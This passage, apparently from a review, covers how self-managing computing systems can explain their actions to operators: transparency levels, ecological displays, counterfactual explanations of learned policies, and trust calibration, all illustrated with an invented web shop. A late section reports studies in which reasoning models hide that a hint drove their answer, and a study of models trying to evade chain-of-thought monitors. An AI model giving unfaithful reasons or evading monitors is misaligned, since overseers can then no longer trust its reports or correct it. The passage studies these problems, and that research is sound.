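In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues did not require this of a display. They thought an operator who has to decide quickly may manage with the proposed action and the expected result, without the reasons. Kubernetes provides a good deal of level 1, parts of level 2 and almost nothing at level 3.

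The web shop shows what each level is worth. Traffic is 900 requests a second, page time is 350 ms, and the manager has just decided to go from fourteen servers to ten. Here is the manager's screen, starting with the action alone. (The forecast figures are invented, like the rest of the shop.)

| Added to the screen | New lines |
|---|---|
| The action alone | Removing 4 servers (14 → 10) |
| Level 1 | Goal: page time under 200 ms, at the lowest cost |
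| | Page time now: 350 ms. Goal not met |
| Level 2 | Database connections: 700. Limit on file: 500 |
| | Connections per server: 50 |
| | Servers needed for present traffic: at least 9 |
| Level 3 | Expected with 10 servers: 500 connections, page time 170 ms within 3 minutes |
| | Likely range: 150 to 195 ms |

With the first line alone, the operator has two graphs and a sentence that seems to contradict them.

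Level 1 arguably makes things worse. She now knows that the manager aims for fast pages and low cost, that the pages are slow, and that servers are being removed. She would naturally conclude, wrongly, that the manager has given up on speed to save money, and nothing shown at level 1 would correct her.

At level 2, she can see that removing servers serves the goal, because the screen now shows that the database is over its limit. She has to do a little arithmetic and know that an overloaded database slows the pages, which someone who runs a web shop probably knows.

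Level 3 adds a forecast that the operator can check. If page time is still 350 ms five minutes later, some part of the reasoning was wrong. This helps in the other version of the story, where the manager's limit predates the database upgrade. An operator who remembers the upgrade will catch the mistake at level 2, when she reads "limit on file: 500", but one who never heard of it has no reason to doubt that line until the forecast fails.

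If the designer showed only levels 1 and 3 to suit a hurried operator, the operator would see that the manager expects ten servers to bring page time down to 170 ms. She would know that the removal was meant to serve the goal, but for the next three minutes she would have to trust that it did. That may be good enough for removing four servers, since she can put them back, but it would be a poor arrangement for deleting a backup.

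### Drawing the constraints

With the lines at level 2, the operator still has to do the calculations, and a real system has hundreds of such lines. An older approach from industrial control rooms tries to turn them into a picture.

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, studied how technicians and plant operators diagnose faults. He found that they move back and forth between what a system is for and what it is made of. His abstraction hierarchy describes one system at five levels, each of which provides the means to the level above. Someone who wants to know why a part is there looks one level up. Someone who wants to know how the system achieves a purpose looks one level down. For the web shop, it might run like this:

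| Level | In the web shop |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Pages in under 200 ms, at the lowest cost |
| Abstract function | The balances that have to hold: capacity at least equal to traffic, connections no higher than the database's limit |
| Generalised function | Serving pages, looking up data, spreading requests over the servers |
| Physical function | Fourteen servers, each with 100 requests a second and 50 connections; one database |
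| Physical form | Which machines these are, and in which building |

The operator's two graphs and server count show her the top of this table and the fourth row. The second row covers what puzzles her, and she can't connect "fourteen servers" to "slow pages" without it.

In a 1992 paper, Kim Vicente and Rasmussen built a design method on the hierarchy and called it ecological interface design. The word "ecological" comes from a school of psychology that studies how people perceive what they can do in their surroundings. The designer works out the constraints at each level and draws them, so that the operator can see when one is broken without calculating it. They worried most about faults that no designer had foreseen. Nobody can write an alarm for such a fault in advance, but it will often upset a balance of mass or energy in the plant, and a display of that balance will show the change.

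For the shop, the drawing could be a horizontal strip marked with numbers of servers from 0 to 20. A number n is workable only if

traffic ÷ 100 ≤ n ≤ connection limit ÷ 50.

The strip shades everything below the first bound and above the second. At 900 requests a second and a limit of 500 connections, the unshaded range runs from 9 to 10, and the marker for the current number is at 14, in the shaded area above it. The operator can see at a glance that the number has to fall.

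Unlike the text lines, the strip also lets users see a limit coming while the pages are still fast. As traffic grows, the left-hand shading spreads to the right, and just past 1,000 requests a second the clear space closes. Beyond that point, no number of servers will work, and the shop needs a bigger database or fewer connections per server. Norman thought the China Airlines crew should have had this kind of warning from their autopilot.

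Chen and colleagues described a military design by Kilgore and Voshell. On a map of unmanned vehicles, the size of an icon shows how soon the vehicle could reach the target, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. An operator who wonders why the software passed over the nearest vehicle can see that its icon is large but faint. In a second design, blocks represent fuel, and the blocks that a new plan would use turn red if they fall below the refuelling line.

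According to Chen and colleagues, studies had consistently found that ecological displays helped operators understand and predict what agents did. Making these displays takes a lot of work, though, because somebody has to identify the constraints before anyone can draw them. Any errors in the constraints also appear in the display. If the limit is really 1,000 connections, the clear space should run from 9 to 20, and users may well find a sharply drawn but wrong boundary harder to doubt than a line of text.

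### What happened when researchers added the levels one by one

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the three levels on college students, who defended a simulated military base with unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning program recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan, and the student picked one. Each student did eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three.

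The program's advice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. The web shop had the same problem with the upgraded database. A student who always accepted the first plan would have been wrong in those three missions, so good decisions depended heavily on whether the display helped people notice the wrong advice.

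Accuracy rose with the level of transparency, as did the students' trust in the program and their ratings of its usability. Their workload did not rise, whether self-reported or measured objectively, and they took no longer to answer, although earlier work had found that extra information takes people more time and effort to use.

A replication suggests that showing more information can slow people down. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Chen's group reviewed several of its own projects, including a version of the same task by Stowers and colleagues. Mercado's level 3 had combined the forecast with its uncertainty, and Stowers separated the two. Students were again most accurate with everything on the screen and again reported no extra workload, but they responded significantly more slowly, presumably because they were reading.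 The review also cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, in which information about the accuracy of sensors improved trust and the classification of targets, but people took longer and worked harder.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a usability study of a similar interface, found that operators performed better when the display showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. A designer who chooses the screen operators prefer may therefore choose the less useful one.

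### The pooled results disagree

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, ran two further studies in which participants picked the best vehicle for a mission with the help of advice that was sometimes wrong. Higher transparency made participants faster but no more accurate. But when the researchers pooled their experiments to date on this task, higher transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered perceived workload and increased trust. The researchers also let participants choose how much information to see. Participants asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but having the choice did not improve their performance. This result doesn't particularly support the common practice of hiding reasons behind a "more" button to keep a screen tidy.

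All of that comes from one group and one task. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues covered a wider range by statistically pooling experiments. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports its findings that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and that it improved situation awareness. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

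Rajabiyazdi was much less positive in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, where she could not conclude from ten studies that transparency improves performance on average. She also ran an experiment in which 24 people used a machine-learning aid to plan maintenance, and found no evidence that showing a rationale for the aid's output led them to rely on it better. These findings contradict the others less than they seem to. If ten studies differ widely, the range of plausible averages will be wide too, and it can include zero even when the true average is a fair-sized benefit. An experiment with 24 people can easily miss a moderate effect. A bigger problem for designers is that different ways of making a system transparent have led to contradictory results even in similar settings, according to the summary of a talk she gave to TORCHI, a Toronto association for human-computer interaction.

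The older review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), is more helpful on that question because it goes through the experiments separately. The reviewers screened 1,575 papers and kept 17. They found an overall trend in favour of transparency, with many exceptions. Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, and only some found an improvement. Workload rose in only two studies and otherwise stayed level or fell.

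Some of the disagreement comes from how studies measure situation awareness. In one study, participants did better on questions about the situation but didn't rate their own awareness any higher. The reviewers suggested that self-ratings may measure confidence instead.

### Why the same idea helps on one screen and fails on another

Two cases show how much depends on the details.

In the first experiment, from the 2018 review by Chen's group, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a program called RoboLeader suggested changes of route. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead". A third version added the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the alternative route, seeing the reason without the time made them less complacent and better at choosing, without increasing their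 perceived workload. When the time was added, results were about the same as with no reason.

The researchers thought the time was ambiguous. "1 hour" could mean how old the report is, how soon the fog will arrive or how long it will last. Haber and Bailey had good reason to tell designers to put a time on displayed information, but the time also needs a label to show what it refers to.

In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the benefit of giving reasons largely disappeared. The software's explanations may be less useful to people who already have the facts. Participants who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others whenever RoboLeader gave its reasons.

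The second case comes closest to a real control room. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the first two concerned automation of single components. The displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and dedicated displays and spoken messages gave more detail. Operators found the work less complex, responded faster to upsets and detected more deviations in the plant. Spoken messages improved operators' ratings of their own situation awareness only when the messages included both which equipment had failed and why.

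The third experiment most resembles a self-managing system. An automatic agent started up the whole plant from cold, and two extra displays showed its current step, any alerts, and its past and present actions. The operators' workload and situation awareness did not change, they met their goals no more often, and they detected fewer deviations than without the extra displays. One possible reason is that they spent time looking at the agent's screens instead of the plant's. Another is that a list of steps is mostly level 1 information, which, judging by the web shop, can be of little use. The kind of automation also differed from the earlier experiments, so this result can't show which explanation is right. It is still a reason for caution about simply giving an autonomic manager its own dashboard.

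Anyone designing for a data centre has to rely on evidence from quite different settings. More than half of the 17 experiments in the review were military, and none was about running computer systems. Twelve used students or other people without expertise in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176. The participants had used the software only briefly, in a simulation with little at stake. An engineer who has watched the same manager for two years will read its screen differently, and may no longer read it at all.

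### A tool, a subordinate or a character?

The lines on the web shop's screen read like instrument output, but they could also be written like messages from a colleague. Designers have long argued over which style is better.

*Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*, published in the magazine *interactions*, records a debate that Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab held at two conferences in 1997. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which the screen shows the objects a person cares about, and the person acts on them directly in quick, reversible steps and sees the results immediately. He thought that people want to feel in control and be responsible for what happens, so they need predictable software. He also thought that human-like programs mislead people about what a machine can do and obscure who is responsible for what it does.

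Maes replied that people now wanted computers to do far more than they could manage by hand, and that many of them were not experts. For some jobs, she argued, they needed a program that ran all the time and acted without being told. She accepted that the user would lose some control, and that people must be able to understand an agent and correct it. She also said that an agent doesn't need a face or a personality, and she wanted agents to have well-designed direct-manipulation interfaces of their own, which left the two positions closer than the title implied.

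On self-managing systems, Maes has the better of one point. When the manager removes four servers, the operator isn't manipulating anything, so a pure tool is not on offer. The relationship is closer to that between a supervisor and a subordinate, who reports what he is working on, why he did what he did and what he expects to happen. That is roughly the content of the three levels. Shneiderman's case still holds for the form in which the operator receives it. Compare two ways of announcing the same decision:

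- "I was getting worried about the database, so I've let four servers go."
- "Removed 4 servers. Database connections 700, limit on file 500."

The first is friendlier, but it drops the one number that might be wrong. It also implies a concern that the software doesn't have, and a reader may suppose that it has noticed whatever a worried engineer would notice. Language-model agents produce sentences of the first kind very readily, so whoever designs the display for one has to decide against them on purpose. (None of the transparency experiments above tested these two styles against each other, so the argument rests on what information survives in each.)

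### The joint-activity heuristics

Current design advice still treats the machine as a colleague, but no longer gives it a face. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer fourteen rules of thumb for making software a good "team player", most of them about what a display should show. They drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them twice, first after eight practitioners used them to evaluate designs and again after thirteen did. This shows that designers can apply the rules, but it is not yet known whether displays that follow them lead to better work. Jalaeian and colleagues call for tests of this.

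Several of the rules restate or extend what earlier researchers asked for:

- Show the current mode, the goals that go with it and the conditions under which the system will switch to another. The A320's display named its mode in small letters and left the rest to the pilot's memory.
- Give people enough to predict the system's next actions, including how the automation itself is changing. This would cover a manager that has revised its model since the operator last looked.
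- Set present values beside past ones and expected ones.
- Show the overall picture and the details together, by organising data and not by removing it.
- Use graphs that are always on view where the situation is complex and uncertain, and keep icons and pop-up messages for simple cases.

Jalaeian and colleagues go further than the three-level model. They want the display to put the data the system is using next to related data from elsewhere, so that a person can spot a mismatch the software has missed. They point out that automation can't reliably detect when its picture of the world is wrong. A car whose sensors are covered in mud may register a clear road as blocked, and the reasons and forecasts it displays will be based on that mistake.

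This would add one more line to the web shop's screen: "Limit on file: 500, entered 14 months ago. Limit reported by the database: 1,000." An operator who had never heard of the upgrade would see the error before the shop lost the four servers, and wouldn't have to wait for a forecast to fail. If the screen can get this number from the database, so can the manager, and somebody should connect the two. But designers can't anticipate every assumption, and only people know some of the relevant facts. If the owner is planning another sale on Friday, the screen can only show that the manager has forecast an ordinary Friday.

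## How can a system explain why it acted?

An operator can see the manager's goal, reasons and forecast on a screen and still have to work out for herself why it removed four servers when she would have added some. That question has several true answers, but most of them would not help her much.

### Four kinds of answer

| Kind of answer | In the web shop |
|---|---|
| Record of events | 14:02:10, page time 350 ms. 14:02:11, number of servers changed from 14 to 10. 14:02:40, four servers stopped |
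| Cause | Fourteen servers held 700 database connections, and the limit on file was 500 |
| Justification by goals | To bring page time under 200 ms at the lowest cost |
| Contrastive explanation | Ten servers hold 500 connections, which is within the limit on file, and can carry the traffic. Sixteen would hold 800 and slow the database further |

A record of events is the easiest of these to produce, but whether it explains anything depends on who reads it. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports a seminar discussion of a car's navigation system that sends the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident on the stretch between. The full log of traffic messages would explain the detour perfectly to an engineer, but it is too long and technical for most drivers, who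 would do better with an accident symbol on the map, even though it contains the same information. The seminar group therefore defined an explanation as something that makes a typical member of a particular group understand the matter.

The cause of an action is whatever made the system choose it. In the web shop, that was the limit of 500 in the manager's store of knowledge. If that limit is out of date, it still caused the removal but did not cause the slow pages. A display can distinguish the two causes by showing "Limit on file: 500" instead of only "cause: database overloaded", which conflates them.

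Justifying an action by its goals links it to what people asked for. *Self-explanation in adaptive systems* argues that the behaviour of these systems should be explained by the requirements it satisfies, because it can emerge in ways that surprise customers and developers. This is a good explanation for the shop's owner, who may only want to know that the software is still working for her. It is a weak one for the operator, because the goal of fast pages at low cost would have justified adding servers just as well, if adding them had worked.

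A contrastive explanation says why the system did one thing rather than another, so it depends on the alternative. If an operator asks why the system removed four servers rather than two, the answer is that the remaining twelve would hold 600 connections, still over the limit. If she asks why it didn't remove six, the answer is that the remaining eight could carry only 800 requests a second, and 900 are arriving. If she asks why it didn't act an hour ago, the answer is that page time was within its target then. These questions are all about the same action, but an operator who asked one could be annoyed to get the answer to another. The software therefore has to know which alternative she has in mind, by asking her or by guessing. In this case, it could safely guess that she wants to know why it didn't add servers.

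Contrasts are most useful when a manager trades one aim against another. Suppose the shop's owner had supplied a full utility function, and the manager chose ten servers over nine because the function gave spare capacity a higher value than the cost of one machine. No single fact about the database explains that choice, so the operator needs to see the advantages and disadvantages of each option. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020) describes a project on explaining the plans of systems that defend themselves against attack. The project's publications include a method by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan for contrastive explanations that focus on such trade-offs.

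### "Why" and "why not"

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) ran the best-known early test of these answers in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*. A context-aware system acts on readings from its surroundings without waiting for a command. More than 200 participants saw examples of such a system at work, with different kinds of automatically generated explanation, and then answered questions that tested their understanding of the system.

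Explaining why the system behaved as it did led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. Explaining why it did not behave in some other way led to lower understanding, though participants who received these explanations still performed adequately.

This is weaker evidence against contrastive explanation than it seems, because a "why not" is only half of a contrast. "I did not add servers because the database would have had more connections" doesn't tell the operator what removing them achieves. "Why not" answers may also help most when the system has just violated a definite expectation. Lim's participants were learning an unfamiliar system from examples, so they had less reason to expect anything in particular than an operator who is looking at two graphs and is about to add a server. The experiment gives a designer good reason to include the plain "why" in every explanation,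 but not to leave the contrast out.

### Weighing an explanation against the delay

Explanations take time to read, and some decisions are urgent. In *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020) treated explaining as one of the actions a self-managing system can choose, and asked when it is worth the time.

Their example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests so that real readers can't get through. The system can do some things by itself, and for others it depends on a human operator, who may know things that it does not. The explanation matters because of what it does to her ability to act well. In a related model, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020), in *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, described an explanation by three properties:

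- its content, meaning the information it gives the operator;
- its effect on what she is then able to do;
- its cost, such as the delay while she reads it.

The planner compares strategies that include an explanation with strategies that don't. It uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates each strategy's expected utility from a model of what might happen and how likely each step is. The system then follows the strategy with the highest expected utility, and explains itself only if that strategy includes an explanation.

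For a single decision, one can reduce the comparison to a line of arithmetic. Let p₀ be the chance that the operator responds correctly without an explanation and p₁ the chance with one. Let V be the value of a correct response, c the cost of each minute's delay, and d the number of minutes the explanation takes. Explaining is worthwhile if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c × d.

Suppose an explanation raises the operator's chance of telling an attack from a rush of readers from 60% to 90%, and a correct response is worth 100 points. The explanation is then worth 30 points. If it takes two minutes and each minute costs 10 points, the system should explain. If each minute costs 20, it should not. (These numbers are invented.)

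The numbers for this calculation are hard to get. The experiments on transparency show that p₁ − p₀ can be large on one screen and roughly zero on another, so a designer can't look it up. A more awkward problem is that the system estimates the value of an explanation from its own model, and people most need an explanation when that model is wrong. An autonomic manager with an outdated limit of 500 connections would calculate that removing four servers is almost certainly right and that the operator has nothing to add. It would then leave out the one line that could have shown her the mistake.

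The calculation also leaves out what the operator learns for the next incident, and it assumes that she must read the explanation before anything happens. Many actions are easy to reverse, so the system can take them at once and show its reasons at the same time, with almost no delay. The calculation is more useful for actions that the operator must carry out or approve.

### When nobody wrote the rule

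So far the manager has followed a rule that a person could state, involving a limit and some division. Many newer systems learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. The result is called a policy, although it has little in common with the policies Kephart described. Nobody wrote it, and it usually consists of the weights in a neural network, so it has no line such as "limit on file: 500" to display on a screen.

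One way around this is to use a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar situation in which the network would have acted differently. This doesn't require looking inside the network. For the web shop, the explanation might be, "With traffic at 1,500 requests a second and a database limit of 1,000, the manager would have added servers." This shows the operator that more traffic alone would not have been enough and draws her attention to the limit.

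In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) present EARL, a software library that produces such explanations by four methods. They tried it on a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme, with five docking stations. Two stations collect more bikes than people rent there, and two others often run short. At each step, the learned policy picks a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and a number of bikes up to ten. Its inputs are 38 facts about the system, such as the weather, the type of day, and the number of bikes at each station. The reward subtracts 100 points for each missing bike and a hundredth of a point for each bike moved, so leaving one customer without a bike lowers the reward as much as moving 10,000 bikes.

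With a reward like that, a goal-based justification is always the same ("to avoid shortages") and doesn't explain why seven bikes went to station 4 this morning. The counterfactual methods try to explain that by finding a state of the system in which the policy would have acted differently.

GANterfactual-RL learns from a large set of recorded states. One neural network changes a state into one in which the system would choose a different action, while another checks whether the result looks real. The three RACCER methods run the simulation instead. They look for a state that is only a few actions away, that the policy would probably reach by itself, and that would follow from those actions with high certainty. The basic version searches a tree of possible actions. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the present, and RACCER-Rewind searches back for what would have had to be different earlier.

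Gajcin and colleagues ran all four on 100 of the 306 states that came up in the simulation, chosen because the difference between the best and the worst action was large. Each method found a counterfactual for 99% of them. The other results differ more:

| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Plausible | Facts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 14 to 16 hours | under a thousandth of a second | 82% | 69% |
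| RACCER | none | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

A counterfactual counted as "plausible" if it passed three checks, one of which was that no station held more bikes than it had room for. Almost one in five of the fast method's answers failed, so a user might be told that the policy would have acted differently if a station with 30 docks had contained 40 bikes. The RACCER methods pass because they are limited to states that the simulation can reach, so they require an accurate simulation.

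The last column is the most discouraging for a human reader, because even the best method changes about 12 of the 38 facts (31%), and the fast one changes about 26. When a dozen facts differ, the operator can't easily tell which of them mattered. Any change of action also counted as an answer in the evaluation, so the results show only that the policy would have done something else, while the operator usually has a particular alternative in mind.

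The basic RACCER method takes slightly over three minutes to produce an explanation. In the web shop, page time would have recovered, or failed to, by then.

### Whether people understand the answers

EARL's figures all measure the explanations, not what people understood after reading them. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge this and call for user studies, though they cite earlier controlled studies in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of learned behaviour.

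Other experiments suggest that even good explanations can fail to inform the people who read them. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 non-experts study a learned program that played a simple strategy game. Some saw maps of what the program was attending to, some saw bars showing the kinds of reward it expected from each action, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the program significantly better than the control group. Knowing only what the program attended to, or only what reward it expected, does not explain much about a decision.

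A more recent study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), tested whether people could identify the goals of programs that had learned to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man from explanations of their behavior. Only one of the four explanation methods led to more correct answers than guessing. Participants were generally overconfident, and their ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand did not track how often they were right. This suggests that asking users which explanations they like is a poor way to choose between them. However, the study covered only one arcade game and a handful of goals, and engineers who know their own system would start with much more information.

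Something similar happened with professionals. According to *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), explanations made fraud analysts more confident in their decisions and more satisfied with the information they had. Their performance did not improve, and they passed on as many cases to others as before, which is odd behaviour for people who have really become more certain. (When explanations encourage people to accept wrong advice, the problem becomes over-reliance, which is a question about trust.)

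*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) had 54 software engineers from universities and industry work through tasks with XRL-DINE, a visual tool that picks out important moments in a learned policy's behaviour and shows why the policy made its decision at each one. The study assessed both how well the engineers did the tasks and how useful and easy to use they found the tool. It was right to measure both, because the two were so far apart for the fraud analysts. The engineers also resemble the people who debug adaptive systems much more closely than players of Ms. Pac-Man do, but an on-call operator has less time than a developer and often knows less about how the software learns.

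### Systems that explain themselves

In most of these cases, a researcher attached an explanation tool to a system from outside. A more ambitious aim is for the system to notice when its behaviour needs explaining and explain it unprompted. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) surveyed attempts at this in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*. Their search in April 2025 found 507 papers, of which they kept 105. Only 24 of those described anything that met their definition of self-explanation, and many of the 24 were mainly concepts, with at most a prototype.

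One proposed scale rates how well systems explain themselves from 0 to 5. At level 1, people can access an explanation while the system runs. At level 2, the system recognises behaviour that needs an explanation and gives one by itself. Level 3 adds different explanations for different audiences. At level 4, people can ask for more detail, or the system adjusts its explanations to them. A level 5 system can explain everything it has done, is doing or will do, as well as what would have happened under other conditions. No working system in the survey exceeds level 2. The operator's question about adding servers is partly a "what if" question, so a full answer would require level 5.

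The scale may make the field look less advanced than it is. The search used terms such as "self-explaining" and "self-diagnosis", so it would easily miss a system that explains itself well under another name. A tool that explains itself only when asked also stays at level 1, however good its answers are, though many operators might prefer such a tool.

In their survey, Beyer and colleagues require an explanation to name the behaviour, give at least one reason for it, and include the important facts behind it. They exclude logs and the popular methods that only rank a system's inputs by importance. The seminar group that discussed the navigation system would have accepted an engineer's log if it made an engineer understand. Excluding logs is reasonable because they leave the work of interpretation to the reader, as the administrators in IBM's field studies knew. But the survey's definition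 concerns the form of an explanation, so a system can satisfy it even if nobody understands the result. The seminar group's definition requires understanding, so the claim that a system explains itself has to be tested on people.

Few researchers test explanations with people. Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations, and many papers used measures that a computer can calculate, because studies with people are slow and expensive.

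### Explanations written by a language model

Language models make it easy to produce explanations that at least sound right. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can be used to explain program code, logs and a system's decision models. The reliability of such an explanation depends heavily on whether the language model made the decision itself.

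Suppose the web shop's manager is an ordinary program that records its numbers, and a language model turns the record into a paragraph for the operator. The model may leave out the limit of 500 or invent a reason, but an operator or another program can check the paragraph against the record.

If a language-model agent chose to remove the servers, there may be no such record of the reasons. The operator sees the chain of reasoning, which is the text the model wrote before deciding. A model can produce a sensible argument for an action that something else determined, so this text may not be a true record of the decision, even though it looks like one. One of the systems in Beyer's survey prompts a language model to classify a web address as safe or fraudulent and to justify its answer in at most forty words. The survey also mentions a language-model system whose evaluation covered the readability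 and coherence of its explanations, but a false explanation can score very well on both.

Researchers call a chain of reasoning faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The method is simple enough to describe in full:

1. Give a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
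2. Ask the question again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint very probably made the difference.
4. Read the chain of reasoning to see whether it mentions having used the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length and detail don't indicate that an explanation is faithful. Newer models have replaced both, and the exact rates may not apply to them.

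The same thing could easily happen in the web shop. An agent reads recent messages, including the owner's complaint about the month's server bill. It then removes four servers and explains the decision in a careful paragraph about database connections. The paragraph may describe the database correctly but not give the agent's actual reason for acting. The operator would then be wrong about what the agent will do tomorrow, when the database is fine but the complaint is still among the messages.

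A serious objection to drawing too much from hints in multiple-choice questions is that a model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When they made tasks hard enough that the models needed written steps to complete them, the models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from a program that read the text, unless they received substantial help. A long diagnosis across many machines might therefore leave a fairly informative written record, but choosing between nine and ten servers would be too easy to give that assurance.

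Operators can test the agent's explanation instead of taking it on trust. An engineer who has a copy of what the agent saw can rerun the decision without the owner's message. If the agent now usually keeps the fourteen servers, the message influenced the decision, regardless of what the explanation said. She would need to repeat the test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, and she would have to suspect the message before she could test it. Even so, this is a much better way to check important decisions than reading the explanation more carefully.

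### Is this a technical problem at all?

In *Making autonomic computing systems accountable* (2003), Anderson, Hartswood and colleagues asked how people who deal with an autonomic system could hold it to account for its behaviour. They concluded that there was "no technological solution", and that designers would have to engage with users and learn at first hand what it is like to be one.

Much of the later evidence supports them. RoboLeader's "1 hour" was accurate, but people apparently didn't know what it referred to. Five minutes with a few users might have revealed this confusion, which nothing in the software could have shown. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, most of the explanation methods failed to do what a user would want from them. Gajcin and colleagues, writing 23 years after Anderson's paper, still had to postpone the question of usefulness to users.

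Taken literally, though, "no technological solution" is too strong, because some of the problems have technical fixes. If the manager never records the limit it used or the options it rejected, it can't show them to the operator, however much time designers spend with her. Kubernetes can't explain a decision from last night if it has since deleted the events. Mercado's students also chose better when the program showed them more of its reasoning. Talking to users can establish which facts the operator needs, but somebody still has to write software that keeps and presents them.

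Accountability also involves assigning responsibility, which neither interviews nor explanations do. Suppose the screen shows "Limit on file: 500, entered 14 months ago", and the operator sees at once why the shop lost four servers it needed. She now understands the decision completely, but the shop still has to decide, preferably before the next upgrade, whether the database engineer, the operator or the owner should have updated that number.

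## How can an interface keep trust in line with reliability?

The web shop's operator can't check everything its manager does, because that would take more time than the manager saves her. She has to let most of its actions through unchecked, and how many depends partly on how much she trusts it. The interface should make her trust accurate, even when that means lowering it, because an operator who trusts an unreliable manager may be worse off than one who doubts it.

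### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of an operator who lets a system act or takes its advice.

A questionnaire about trust can't replace observing what operators do, because people's use of automation often doesn't match their trust in it. Price (2012) points out in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* that an operator with a heavy workload may have no time to do the job herself and so rely on automation she distrusts. Another may trust a tool but leave it off because setting it up takes longer than doing the work by hand. Self-confidence also affects use. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled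 on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual names for problems in how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is under-reliance, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), misuse and disuse are both common. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without enough thought for its effect on people's performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, much as Bainbridge described, and this can lead to misuse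 and disuse.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If the shop's manager is right 95% of the time and the operator expects it to be right about that often, her trust is calibrated, at least on average. Lee and See add two properties because an average can obscure a lot of variation.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the manager is right 99% of the time on ordinary days and 60% of the time during a sale. An operator's trust has poor resolution if they expect the manager to be right 96% of the time on ordinary days and 93% of the time during a sale.

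Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular function or moment. If the manager chooses the number of servers well but schedules backups badly, an operator whose trust has high functional specificity will trust it only with the first task. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it will drop the day the database upgrade makes the manager's model wrong, not three weeks later.

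People can trust some of a system's functions more than others. In the experiments Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually after the repair. An equation with this kind of delay accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

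A simplified version shows what the delay can do. Suppose the manager's reliability drops overnight from 95% to 60%, and each day the operator's trust closes a fifth of the gap between what she expects and what the manager delivers. After five days she expects it to be right

60 + 35 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 71% of the time,

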